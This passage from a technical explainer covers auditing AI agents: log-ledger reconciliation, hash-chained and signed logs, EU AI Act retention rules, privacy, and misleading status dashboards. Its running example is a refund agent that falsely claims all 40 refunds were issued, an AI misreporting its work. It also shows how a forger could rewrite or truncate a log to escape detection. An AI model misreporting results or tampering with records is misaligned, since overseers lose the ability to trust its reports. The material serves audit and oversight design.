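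| Timeout | Refund present | 0 to 2 | The payment went through but the reply got lost |
| Timeout | No refund | 0 to 2 | The customer is still owed the money |
| Refused | No refund | 1 | The approval rule worked |
| Refused | Refund present | 0 | Somebody paid by another route |
| No entry | Refund present | 0 | A call bypassed the recorder, or the log has lost an entry |
| Succeeded | No refund | 0 | The log is wrong, or the ledger extract covers the wrong account or dates |

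An auditor needs the ledger to find out whether the two requests that timed out went through, and the log to confirm that an approval rule stopped the $450 refund. Comparing the two records is the only way to detect a payment that bypassed the recorder or an entry that somebody deleted.

Comparing totals is not enough, because a ledger with 38 refunds could mean either that one of the timed-out payments went through or that both failed and somebody made a payment the log does not contain. The two records therefore need a shared identifier. In the system studied in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a policy service decides on each tool call before it runs, and the record of that decision includes an operation identifier linking it to the request. Such an identifier would help with the refunds if the harness passed it to the payment service and that service stored it.

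*Mandato* (2026), a proposal for a proxy that checks an agent's authority, defines audit completeness as the share of calls observed by the receiving system that have a matching log record. If the ledger contained 38 refunds and the log had records for 37 of them, completeness would be 97%. *Mandato* treats any gap as a defect, but its target of 100% is part of a test plan and not yet a result. The measure also doesn't detect false log records. A record marked "succeeded" with no payment behind it would leave the score at 100%, so the company also has to check the log's records against the ledger.

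The log and the ledger aren't fully independent. The word "succeeded" in the harness log comes from the payment service's reply, so an error inside the service could appear in both. But different companies control the two records. Someone at Marsh's company who wanted to hide a refund could edit the log but would also need to alter the other company's ledger. If Marsh's company ran its own payment system and the same administrator controlled both records, a match would be much weaker evidence.

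### The integrity scale

Reconciliation can't check log entries that have no counterpart elsewhere, such as the refusal. For those entries, an auditor has to know whether anyone could have changed the log unnoticed. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such changes on a four-level scale.

| Level | Protection | If somebody changes "timeout" to "succeeded" |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | An ordinary file or database table | Nothing reveals the change |
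| 1: append-only | The store does not allow deletion or reordering | The scale promises no cryptographic check on the entry's content |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before | The next entry's fingerprint no longer matches |
| 3: signed | A digital signature covers each entry or batch | The signature fails, and an outsider can check this without relying on the original system |

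In their survey of earlier approaches to overseeing agents, Nian and colleagues found only two with any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection for the record.

The levels differ in what they protect against as well as in strength. A hash chain can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one, while an append-only store prevents deletion if its controls work. The two therefore work best together, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends combining them for internal audits by keeping a hash chain on storage that lets software write each record once and never change it.

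A company also can't raise a log's level after the fact. If Marsh's company signed the refund log a month after the run, the signature would protect the log from then on but, as Nian and colleagues point out, wouldn't reveal changes made during that month.

### A chain of three records

In Sharif's format, each record stores a SHA-256 hash of the complete previous record. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 characters. The software first writes the record in one fixed layout, because a single extra space would otherwise change the result:

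> previous fingerprint stored in record N = SHA-256(record N − 1)

Each record stores a fingerprint of the previous record, including the fingerprint stored there, so each new fingerprint depends on the whole history. The first record stores an empty value because no record comes before it.

Nobody can work out SHA-256 comfortably by hand, so this example replaces it with a toy rule. Add the call number, the amount in cents, a code for the result (1 for succeeded, 2 for timeout, 3 for refused) and seven times the stored previous fingerprint, then keep the last three digits. Applied to three calls from the refund run, as if they were the whole log, the rule gives:

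```
Record 1   call 118   $260.00   succeeded   previous: none
           118 + 26000 + 1 + 7 × 0   = 26119   fingerprint 119

Record 2   call 131   $38.50    timeout     previous: 119
           131 + 3850 + 2 + 7 × 119  = 4816    fingerprint 816

Record 3   call 152   $450.00   refused     previous: 816
           152 + 45000 + 3 + 7 × 816 = 50867   fingerprint 867
```

Suppose somebody later changes the timeout in record 2 to "succeeded". The result code falls from 2 to 1, the sum falls to 4815, and the fingerprint becomes 815, but record 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 816. A checking program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch and reports a break at record 3, although the edit was in record 2. The program can't recover the original entry, so the company needs a second copy to see it.

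The toy rule is easy to cheat. A forger who also changed $38.50 to $38.51 would bring the sum back to 4816, and the chain would still pass the check. SHA-256 is useful because there is no publicly known practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

A more thorough forger can leave record 2 as "succeeded" and replace the 816 in record 3 with 815. The sum for record 3 is then 50860 and its fingerprint is 860, so all three records are consistent. The only trace is that the latest fingerprint has changed from 867 to 860, and nobody will notice unless they have kept the old one.

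### Deleted endings and fingerprints held elsewhere

Deleting records from the end is even easier. If somebody removes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match because they contain nothing about record 3. The final entries in the full refund log include the refused $450 payment and the agent's false message. Somebody who cut the log just before the refusal at 10:44:20 would remove the best evidence of both, and the remaining chain would still pass every check.

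Bindschaedler and colleagues measured this weakness. They edited or deleted events at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events, and a plain hash chain caught nine out of ten. It missed the change to the last event because no event follows it. The 90% detection rate depends on the ten positions they chose. It would be far higher for edits at random positions, but a forger can choose where to edit. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a log that is signed as well as chained but has the same gap. The log reveals edits and deletions from the middle, but not deletions from the end, because nothing records how long the chain should be.

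The remedy is to have someone else hold the latest fingerprint and the number of records, which are 867 and 3 for the toy chain. Anyone who receives a log that ends in 816 after two records then knows that a record is missing. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source recorder for agents, calls this holder a witness. A witness that the company runs itself can reassure the company but gives its customers no reason to trust the log. The developer of halo-record hopes to earn money from a hosted witness service, so he has an interest in this argument, but it holds regardless.

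Sharif's draft builds something similar into the log. The closing record of a session contains a hash of all the earlier fingerprints and, preferably, a count of the records. The draft recommends storing the hash in a separate append-only system. This protects finished sessions, but a session that crashes has no closing record, so the monitoring system has to detect the crash and write one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to put the latest fingerprint. A company can sign it and send it to the other party, register it in a public append-only log, have a timestamping service certify it, or publish it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The first three require both sides to agree in advance on whom to trust. Publishing on a blockchain avoids this. With one fingerprint for every 100 events, it would cost an estimated $6,885 per 100,000 events on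 Ethereum's main network, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They think a blockchain is justified only when the parties have no agreed intermediary. Marsh's company could instead send each day's fingerprint to its outside auditor.

An outside copy also reveals when a company keeps two versions of a log (a fork), such as a full one for its auditor and one without the $450 refusal for the customer. Each version can be a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten forks and found that checks on the log alone caught none of them, while comparison with the published fingerprints caught them all.

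A forger can freely rewrite anything recorded since the last outside copy. The refund run produced fewer than 100 events, so a system that published a fingerprint after every 100 events would not have published one by the time the agent sent its final message. For short runs, sending a fingerprint every few minutes and at the end of each session works better.

### What a valid signature proves

To sign a record, software combines the record's fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. A forger who recalculates every fingerprint still can't produce valid new signatures without the private key.

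A valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact or that the claims are true, as Kainan and Hershman say of their own format. If the harness signed the agent's final message, "I have issued all 40 refunds", the signature would be valid even if the message was false. The signature would only make it harder for the company to deny later that the agent had sent the message.

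The value of a signature also depends on who controls the key. An agent that can use the key can sign a false record. If Marsh's company holds it, the company can delete an entry, rebuild the chain and sign everything again, which is another reason to keep fingerprints elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that no scheme of this kind can guarantee the truth of entries written after an intruder takes over the recording machine, so it can protect only the earlier ones.

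### In-toto statements and the IETF draft

Kainan and Hershman sign their records with in-toto, an existing framework for proving how software was made. An in-toto statement contains a subject (what the statement is about), a claim type and the claims themselves. A signed envelope holds the statement. For the refunds, the subject could be the support case, and the claims would list Marsh as owner and give the location and SHA-256 hash of the session log. If anyone later changed the log, its hash would no longer match the one in the signed statement.

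The envelope can't prevent deletion, so Kainan and Hershman place a gate between the agent's work and its release. The gate blocks the work if the statement is missing, the signature fails or a log does not match its hash. This works well for software, where a finished change can wait for the check, but less well for refunds, because the recorder signs the statement when the process is complete, and by then the money has gone. The gate also can't detect sessions that the recorder failed to capture. Kainan and Hershman accept that the completeness of the record depends on trusting the recorder.

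Kuehlewind and Birkholz, who work at the telecoms company Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, designed an architecture meant to rely less on any single recorder. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual draft, which expired on 19 November 2026. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records and link them with a shared identifier. Marsh's screen would record her instruction and approval, the agent's side would record the 40 calls, and the payment service would record the requests it received. An auditor could then compare the three records of the $260 refund.

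The draft adds two optional protections. Attestation provides evidence about the software environment that produced a record, which helps establish whether the record is authentic. A transparency log is an append-only register that issues receipts, which can be used to check whether a record existed as claimed. A receipt for the log's refusal entry would prevent anyone from later denying that the entry existed, but it would not show that the entry was correct.

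The IETF design handles missing records better than a signed statement does, because a call that the agent's side leaves out should still appear in the service's records. According to the draft, the design offers no remedy if the service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the parts collude. It is also much harder to adopt than signed statements. Marsh's company could start producing in-toto statements with its own software, but the IETF design requires the payment service to accept the shared identifier and give auditors its records. Until services do this, the company can get much of the same benefit by matching the log against the ledger.

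### The cost of checking and recording every call

Aegis intercepts each tool call, scans its arguments for signs of an attack and checks them against policy. Yuan and colleagues measured the delay this adds over 1,000 consecutive calls. The median was 8.3 milliseconds (a chart in the same paper gives 8.1), and the delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds in 5% of calls and 23.1 in 1%. They put a typical model response at 1 to 30 seconds, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a fast response. Over the 40 refund calls, it would add up to a third of a second in a run of about 45 minutes.

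The figure comes from a local installation, and a gateway in another data centre would add network time. The developers of Aegis measured it themselves, and Nian and colleagues, who cite the result, say that independent replication would strengthen their case. Results from other prototypes are consistent with the Aegis figure. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) times the signing and checking of single records, and *Proof of Execution* (2026) measures a recorder combined with a policy gateway.

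| Task | Source | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Sign one record | *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* | 0.023 ms |
| Check one signature | *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* | 0.067 ms |
| Write one hash-chained event | Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.048 ms |
| Check identity and policy, and log the action | Nguyen and Husain | 0.174 ms |
| Check policy and seal the record | *Proof of Execution* | 2.7 ms |
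| Intercept and scan the call, and check policy | Yuan and colleagues | 8.3 ms |

The researchers used different machines and workloads, so small differences between rows mean little. The table suggests that fingerprints and signatures take very little of the total time, and that deciding whether to allow a call takes most of it. A company that found 8.3 milliseconds too slow could therefore simplify the checks and keep the signatures. Percentages can mislead, because the same few milliseconds are a larger share of a shorter task. *Proof of Execution* reports an overhead of 65.9% on its smallest task and 4.4% on large batches.

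False alarms can be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common method of attack. The rate therefore depends on the agent's work. An agent that writes such queries all day would trigger more alarms, while a refund agent that sends only a customer number and an amount might trigger none. Yuan and colleagues suggest making an exception for the affected tool and keeping the rule for other tools.

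Waiting for a person takes longer than any of the software steps. Aegis pauses the agent when a call needs human review and allows five minutes for an answer. Marsh took almost seven and a half minutes to approve the $260 refund, so her approval would have come too late under that limit.

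## Setting retention, access and privacy under the law

A company with a trustworthy log must decide how long to keep it and who may read it. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months. Data-protection law, by contrast, requires them to hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

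The Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Or its intended use can appear in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and some uses of biometric identification.

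The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. If Helen Marsh's company had bought its refund agent, the seller would be the provider and her company the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
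| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can oversee and stop it | While it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control | Six months for logs |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other system, the provider must work out the fields from those purposes. A lending agent's log that held only start and end times would probably fall short, but the Act doesn't say whether the log must include tool arguments,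 approvals or the prompts passed to subagents.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A "stop" button on the refund agent would meet part of this requirement, but it couldn't recall payments the agent had already sent.

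IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wants deployers to have evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. The refund log has most of this evidence. Marsh is the reviewer, she can approve refunds above $200, and a request above that amount triggers her review. But there is no escalation route. The $450 request failed after 30 minutes without an answer, and nobody else learned of it.

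The European Commission's *Article 26* requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other law, especially data-protection law, sets a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial regulation already requires. Article 19 has nearly the same wording for providers.

Both articles cover only logs under the company's control, which matters when an agent runs on a model provider's servers. If the provider deletes a session after 30 days and Marsh's company never exported it, the company will have no log of it in month five. Default retention periods differ between products and can change, so the company should check the provider's current terms and copy each session to its own storage when the run ends. A long default period also leaves customers' data on the provider's servers after the company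 has deleted its own copy.

Six months of logs may also be too little for a company to defend itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the European Commission's AI Office five years from an infringement to fine the companies it supervises directly. A company that deleted its logs after six months could face a case about events it can no longer reconstruct. The AI Office can also order those companies to retain data and documents, so they need a way to pause automatic deletion.

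### Agents outside these duties

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list repaying overcharged customers and the agent isn't a safety component. Most agents that write software or sort email are probably not high-risk either, for the same reasons. The duties apply much more clearly to an agent that rejects loan applications from individuals or ranks job candidates.

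A provider can lose this exemption through its marketing. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening job applicants. Read literally, this would apply the Article 26 duties even to a company that used such an agent only to handle refunds. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

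Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats linked agents as one system when their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. A subagent that only collected applicants' payment histories would therefore belong to the same high-risk system as the agent that refused them credit. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by changing an agent's purpose. If Marsh's company adapted its refund agent to decide which customers may buy on credit, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system.

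### Which dates now apply

The Digital Omnibus moved the start of the logging and oversight duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Older copies of the Act may still show the original dates. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the *Article 12* page shows the new dates, but the Article 19 page gives 2 August 2026.

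A high-risk system already on the market before the duties begin to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for years better than an agent whose provider replaces the model every few months. The amended articles do not specify whether a new model is a significant change in design. A provider that relies on the exemption will need version records to show what changed and when, even though it is exempt from the logging duty.

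The Omnibus moves AI in machinery under the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to those rules, including requirements on logs and oversight, by 2 August 2028.

### Standards for logs and agent identity

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest, including the one on logging, were still in development.

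In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* says the international draft sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The standard would therefore give companies a shared way to describe an event, which Article 12 does not.

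The European draft would connect that model to the Act. According to VDE, a German technology association, it covers how to choose events based on risk, which events a deployer needs for monitoring, and what the instructions for use must include about logs. It also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users. This draft matters more to a company that has to prove compliance, because the presumption of conformity would come from the European standard.

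Neither would necessarily settle the format for recording an agent's session. Both cover AI systems in general, and even with a common event model, companies could still decide for themselves how to record a subagent or a refused tool call. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, in a listing from early 2026, gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard, which would leave less than six months before the first duties apply.

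In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise agents, and how an agent's actions could be traced to a person's authorisation. The AI Act leaves open whether the refund agent should have its own credentials and how a payment service would recognise them, and this work could settle both questions. The paper is an early step that invites comments and imposes no duties.

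### Reporting deadlines and slow archives

Incident laws indirectly limit how long developers of the most advanced models can take to search their logs, because a developer might need its logs to meet a reporting deadline. California's SB 53 gives these developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. Neither deadline applies to Marsh's company, and retention periods don't set how quickly a company must be able to search its logs.

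If a developer keeps older logs in cheap storage that takes two days to restore, California's 15-day deadline would leave 13 days to read them, and New York's 72-hour deadline would leave 24 hours. A large number of sessions would also make the deadline harder to meet. Kainan and Hershman mention the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages they were not supposed to share. Reading one session per agent within 72 hours would mean finishing one every 3.6 minutes, day and night.

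A first report doesn't need a complete explanation, so investigators don't have to read everything by the deadline. But they do have to find the affected sessions, and for that they need a searchable index of times, versions, tools and outcomes. The index can stay in fast storage while the bulky text moves to the archive. A deployer of a high-risk system in the EU has even less time once it identifies a serious incident, because Article 26 requires it to inform the provider "immediately".

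### The conflict between complete logs and privacy

A complete refund log contains customers' names and payment histories, and may contain card numbers or an access token that a tool returned by mistake. The Digital Omnibus confirms that the AI Act does not affect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a company that is required to keep logs must still follow the GDPR in deciding what to put in them.

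Ezell and colleagues address part of the conflict by separating what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep and give investigators on request. Public incident databases are voluntary and usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. A company can preserve that material as evidence without publishing it by restricting access, but it must still protect it from theft and misuse.

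The company can also reduce what it stores. Each method removes something that an investigator might later want.

| Method | What it protects | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: remove sensitive text before saving | Passwords, card numbers, private messages | The missing text may have caused the failure |
| Fingerprints in place of content | The content, if nobody can guess it | The investigator can check a suspected value but cannot read the original |
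| Tiered retention: delete detail first | Older personal data | A late complaint may arrive after the useful detail has gone |
| Restricted access | Everything, against casual reading | Waiting for permission uses up time |

Redaction works best for secrets that no investigator needs. The log can omit the refund agent's token, for example, as long as it keeps an identifier for the token. Customers' messages are harder to redact because an investigator may need to check them for hidden instructions, like those in the EchoLeak email. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code, such as "customer 17", preserves more information than blanking every name, because an investigator can still see that two payments went to the same person.

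A fingerprint, or hash, may not hide a log entry's content if that content is easy to guess. Suppose the company stores only a plain SHA-256 hash of each customer number and amount together. With 1,000 customer numbers and every amount from $0.01 to $1,000.00, there are 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million combinations. An ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and match the results to the log. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it and storing that value elsewhere. The hash may still count as personal data while the company can link it to a customer.

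Deletion also conflicts with tamper protection. In the toy hash chain for the refund log, the timeout record for $38.50 has the fingerprint 816. If the company later erased the amount, a checking program would calculate:

> 131 + 0 + 2 + 7 × 119 = 966

The result no longer matches 816, so a lawful deletion would look like tampering. Kainan and Hershman's signed statements have a similar problem. The signature covers every field, including the owner's login or email address, so removing that identifier later would invalidate the signature.

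The solution is to decide before signing which parts will have to be deleted. The company puts personal data in a separate file and only a randomised fingerprint of that file in the chain, so deleting the file leaves the chain intact. The log should also record the deletion and the rule behind it, so that an investigator can tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious gap.

### Records of employees' behaviour

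The refund log also records Marsh's work. It shows that she took seven minutes and 29 seconds to approve one request and left another unanswered for half an hour. A manager could collect such times over a year and rank the support staff by speed.

The log does not show whether Marsh was in a meeting or whether the second notification reached her. Ranking people by response time could also weaken oversight, because staff who know they are judged on speed have a reason to approve requests without reading them. An auditor needs the times to establish that approval came before payment, but a manager can run the refund process without a table of each person's average response time.

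Article 26 requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before the workers become subject to a high-risk system at work. Annex III also covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If Marsh's company fed its approval logs to an AI tool that scored employees, that tool could be high-risk even though the refund agent was not.

### A retention plan for the refund run

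Suppose the law where Marsh's company operates requires it to keep payment records for seven years, and the company accepts complaints about refunds for 12 months. It could adopt the following plan, which includes one extra month to handle complaints that arrive on the last day.

| Part of the record | Form | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, result, times, session and ledger numbers | In full | 7 years | Finance staff and auditors |
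| Approval rule, approvals, refusals and software versions | In full, with codes in place of staff names | 7 years | Finance staff and auditors |
| List matching staff codes to names | In full | 7 years | Head of internal audit |
| Credentials | Identifier only | 7 years | Security staff and auditors |
| Customer numbers in the agent's calls | In full | 13 months | Support staff on the case and auditors |
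| Marsh's instruction, the customer list and the final message | Without card numbers and contact details | 13 months | Marsh and auditors |
| Reasoning trace and raw replies from the payment service | Without passwords and tokens | 30 days | Developers assigned to a fault |

The approval for the $260 refund is kept with the payment record for seven years because it is needed to check whether the refund followed the $200 rule. Customer numbers are removed from the session log earlier. Removing them limits who can see a customer's name, but it doesn't make the record anonymous, because finance staff can still identify the customer through the ledger number.

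The 30-day limit is the riskiest part of the plan. If customer C-022 complained on day 45, the log would still show the timeout and the ledger would show whether the money had arrived, but the trace that might explain why the agent reported 40 refunds would be gone. The company should keep the whole session for 13 months whenever the final message doesn't match the recorded results, as happened here, or any refund remains unresolved. The company would still delete most traces after 30 days.

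If the agent became high-risk, the company should extend those 30 days to at least six months, because the Act doesn't say whether a reasoning trace counts as part of the automatic log. The company should also suspend deletion for any session that is subject to a retention order or an open dispute. Each time someone opens restricted material, the system should record who opened it, when and why. Auditors should be able to get emergency access outside office hours.

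## Deriving a status from the log

Most people who follow an agent's work never open its log and see only a short status on a project board. Software often derives that status from the log by fixed rules. Each rule pairs a condition with a label, such as "if the latest event is a question to the user, show 'awaiting input'". The rules also need to use the time since the last event, because a crashed agent sends nothing that could trigger a rule.

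### Linear's rules

An agent reports to Linear by sending activities of five types. A thought is an internal note. An action describes a tool call, with or without its result. An elicitation is a request to the user for information or confirmation, a response contains a final result, and an error records a failure. A sixth type, the prompt, contains a message from the user. Agents cannot create prompts, so they cannot fake a user's answer to their questions.

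Before Linear introduced sessions, agents had no common way to acknowledge a request. Senthil Nathan, in *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK*, recalls that some apps responded with an emoji, others with a comment, and some not at all. Linear now sets each session to one of six states based on its latest activity. The documentation doesn't list which activity produces which state, but the definitions suggest the pairs below. The time limits come from Linear's *Interaction Best Practices*.

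| Latest activity | Time since then | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Under 10 seconds | Pending |
| None yet | 10 seconds or more | Unresponsive (a warning, not one of the six states) |
| Thought or action | Under 30 minutes | Active |
| Thought or action | 30 minutes or more | Stale |
| Elicitation | Any | Awaiting input |
| Error | Any | Error |
| Response | Any | Complete |

The table assumes that the 30 minutes run from the latest activity and that a session waiting for a person does not go stale. The documentation doesn't specify either point, but it states that a stale session recovers as soon as the agent sends another activity.

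The whole calculation has two inputs:

> label = rule(type of latest activity, time since that activity)

Two sessions whose latest activities have the same type and age therefore get the same label, whatever happened earlier in each.

### The refund run, event by event

If the refund agent reports to Linear, the harness turns each tool call into an action, each approval request into an elicitation, and the final message into a response.

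| Time | Event | Label | Problems so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | The $260 refund needs approval | Awaiting input | None |
| 10:09:42 | The $260 refund succeeds | Active | None |
| 10:11:35 | The refund to C-022 times out | Active | One unknown |
| 10:12:06 | The refund to C-023 times out | Active | Two unknown |
| 10:14:20 | The $450 refund needs approval | Awaiting input | Two unknown |
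| 10:44:20 | The harness refuses the $450 refund | Active | Two unknown, one refused |
| 10:46:48 | "I have issued all 40 refunds." | Complete | Two unknown, one refused |

The board's final status is "complete", although the log confirms only 37 of the 40 refunds. The timeouts did not change the label because a timeout is the result of an action. The label would have changed to "error" only if the agent or harness had sent a separate error activity. Even then, the next refund call would have replaced the "error" label.

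The label was most useful between 10:14:20 and 10:44:20, when it correctly read "awaiting input". Helen Marsh could have saved the $450 refund by noticing it. After the label went back to "active", the board no longer showed that a customer was waiting for her decision.

Software can produce a better status by counting the results of every call in the log. A status of "40 calls: 37 succeeded, 2 timed out, 1 refused" would have warned Marsh at once. But if the agent had skipped a customer whose refund would have succeeded, the software would have counted 39 calls, and nothing in the status would have shown that one was missing. A warning for every failed call would also appear on many successful runs by coding agents, which often run a test, see it fail and fix the fault.

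### The states that GitHub, A2A and MCP use

GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, displays four labels for an agent's session: queued, working, waiting for review, and completed. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for agent tasks* lists eight states that software can retrieve for a task, which may contain several sessions. The states "failed", "timed_out" and "cancelled" have no obvious counterpart among the four labels. A manager who reads only the labels may therefore get less detail about a task than the API provides.

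The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for delegating work from one agent to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, counts nine task states in the current version, one of which is a placeholder for an unknown state. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, "completed" means that the task finished successfully, and "rejected" means that the agent decided not to perform it. The protocol also has separate states for a task that needs more information and one that needs someone to log in.

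A2A assumes that the delegating agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. The delegating agent has no log from which to infer the task's state, so it has to accept the state that the other agent declares. In Ghumare's shortened version of a sample program from the A2A project, the agent runs its function, sends the output and declares the task completed with the message "Done!", without checking the output. That is acceptable in a teaching example, but a refund agent built the same way would declare success even if the refund was refused.

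The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents use tools, and an extension to it covers tool calls that take a long time. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* treats each such call as a task with one of five statuses. A task can be "completed" even if the tool itself returned an error, because "failed" applies only to errors in the protocol's own messages. If the $450 refund ran as an MCP task and the payment tool returned "refused" as an error, the task's status would be "completed".

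An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol definitions had the opposite rule and counted a tool's error as "failed". A company that moved to the July 2026 version could therefore see refused refunds change from "failed" to "completed" on its dashboard, even though they were still refused. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, presents the new rule as a clearer separation between protocol errors and task errors. The rule is sensible for a program that reads the error inside the result, but it makes a dashboard that copies only the status misleading.

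| Situation | Linear | GitHub board | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | Pending | Queued | Submitted | None |
| Under way | Active | Working | Working | Working |
| Needs a person's answer | Awaiting input | None | Input required, authentication required | Input required |
| Awaits review | None | Waiting for review | None | None |
| Finished | Complete | Completed | Completed | Completed, even with a tool error |
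| Went wrong | Error | None | Failed | Failed, for protocol errors only |
| Stopped or declined | None | None | Cancelled, rejected | Cancelled |
| Silent too long | Stale | None | None | None |

Only GitHub's board has a label for work that is waiting for review. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that a session with Copilot, GitHub's agent, ends automatically when the agent finishes. Review comes afterwards, so the end of a session is not evidence that anyone has looked at the result.

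### How inferred labels go wrong

A wrong label does more damage when other software acts on it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes Symphony, a program that assigns each task in a project tracker to its own coding agent. According to Vaughan's *OpenAI Symphony* (2026), the program skips tasks that depend on unfinished ones and stops an agent when its task moves to a finished state in the tracker, Linear. Suppose a similar program ran Marsh's refunds, and a second task was to email all 40 customers that their money had arrived. If someone moved the refund task to "done" because the session showed "complete", the second agent would start sending the emails, three of which might be false.

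An agent can appear active without making progress. Any thought or action keeps a Linear session "active", even a repeat of the same failed call. If the refund agent had retried customer C-022 every 35 seconds for an hour, the board would have shown it as active the whole time, despite about 100 useless attempts. In the log, this appears as repeated calls with the same arguments and no new successes. Linear's 10-second test has a similar weakness. An agent can also pass it by attaching a link to its own dashboard, so passing proves that some software received the request, but not that a model has started on it. The time since the last newly completed refund is a better measure of progress than the time since the last event.

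The opposite error affects agents that work for long periods without sending updates. If the refund agent started a 45-minute search through old invoices and sent nothing until it finished, Linear's label would read "stale" for the last 15 minutes. The log would show a tool call without a result, then a normal result once the search finished. A shorter limit finds dead sessions sooner but produces more of these false alarms. The sample configuration for OpenSymphony, an independently developed program for running agents, sets a stall limit of five minutes, compared with Linear's 30.

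The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* guide for C# programmers describes a similar trade-off for tasks that remain in "input required" after the user's software has answered every question. By default, the software gives up after 60 consecutive checks without a new question, which takes one minute at one check per second and five minutes at one check every five seconds. The guide warns that a low limit causes false alarms with slow servers and a high one can hide faulty servers. For quiet computations, setting each tool's limit according to how long it usually takes would work better than using one limit for all tools. Regular "still running" signals also prevent false alarms, but a program that is stuck and making no progress can send them too.

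An agent can also be blocked while its label shows it as working. If the harness had sent the $450 refund to Linear as an ordinary action and then held it for approval, the board would have shown "active" for half an hour, even though the log contained an unanswered request for approval. The same error occurs when an agent continues with other refunds while one awaits approval, because the newest action replaces the request as the latest activity. An unanswered request should therefore determine the label, regardless of any later activity.

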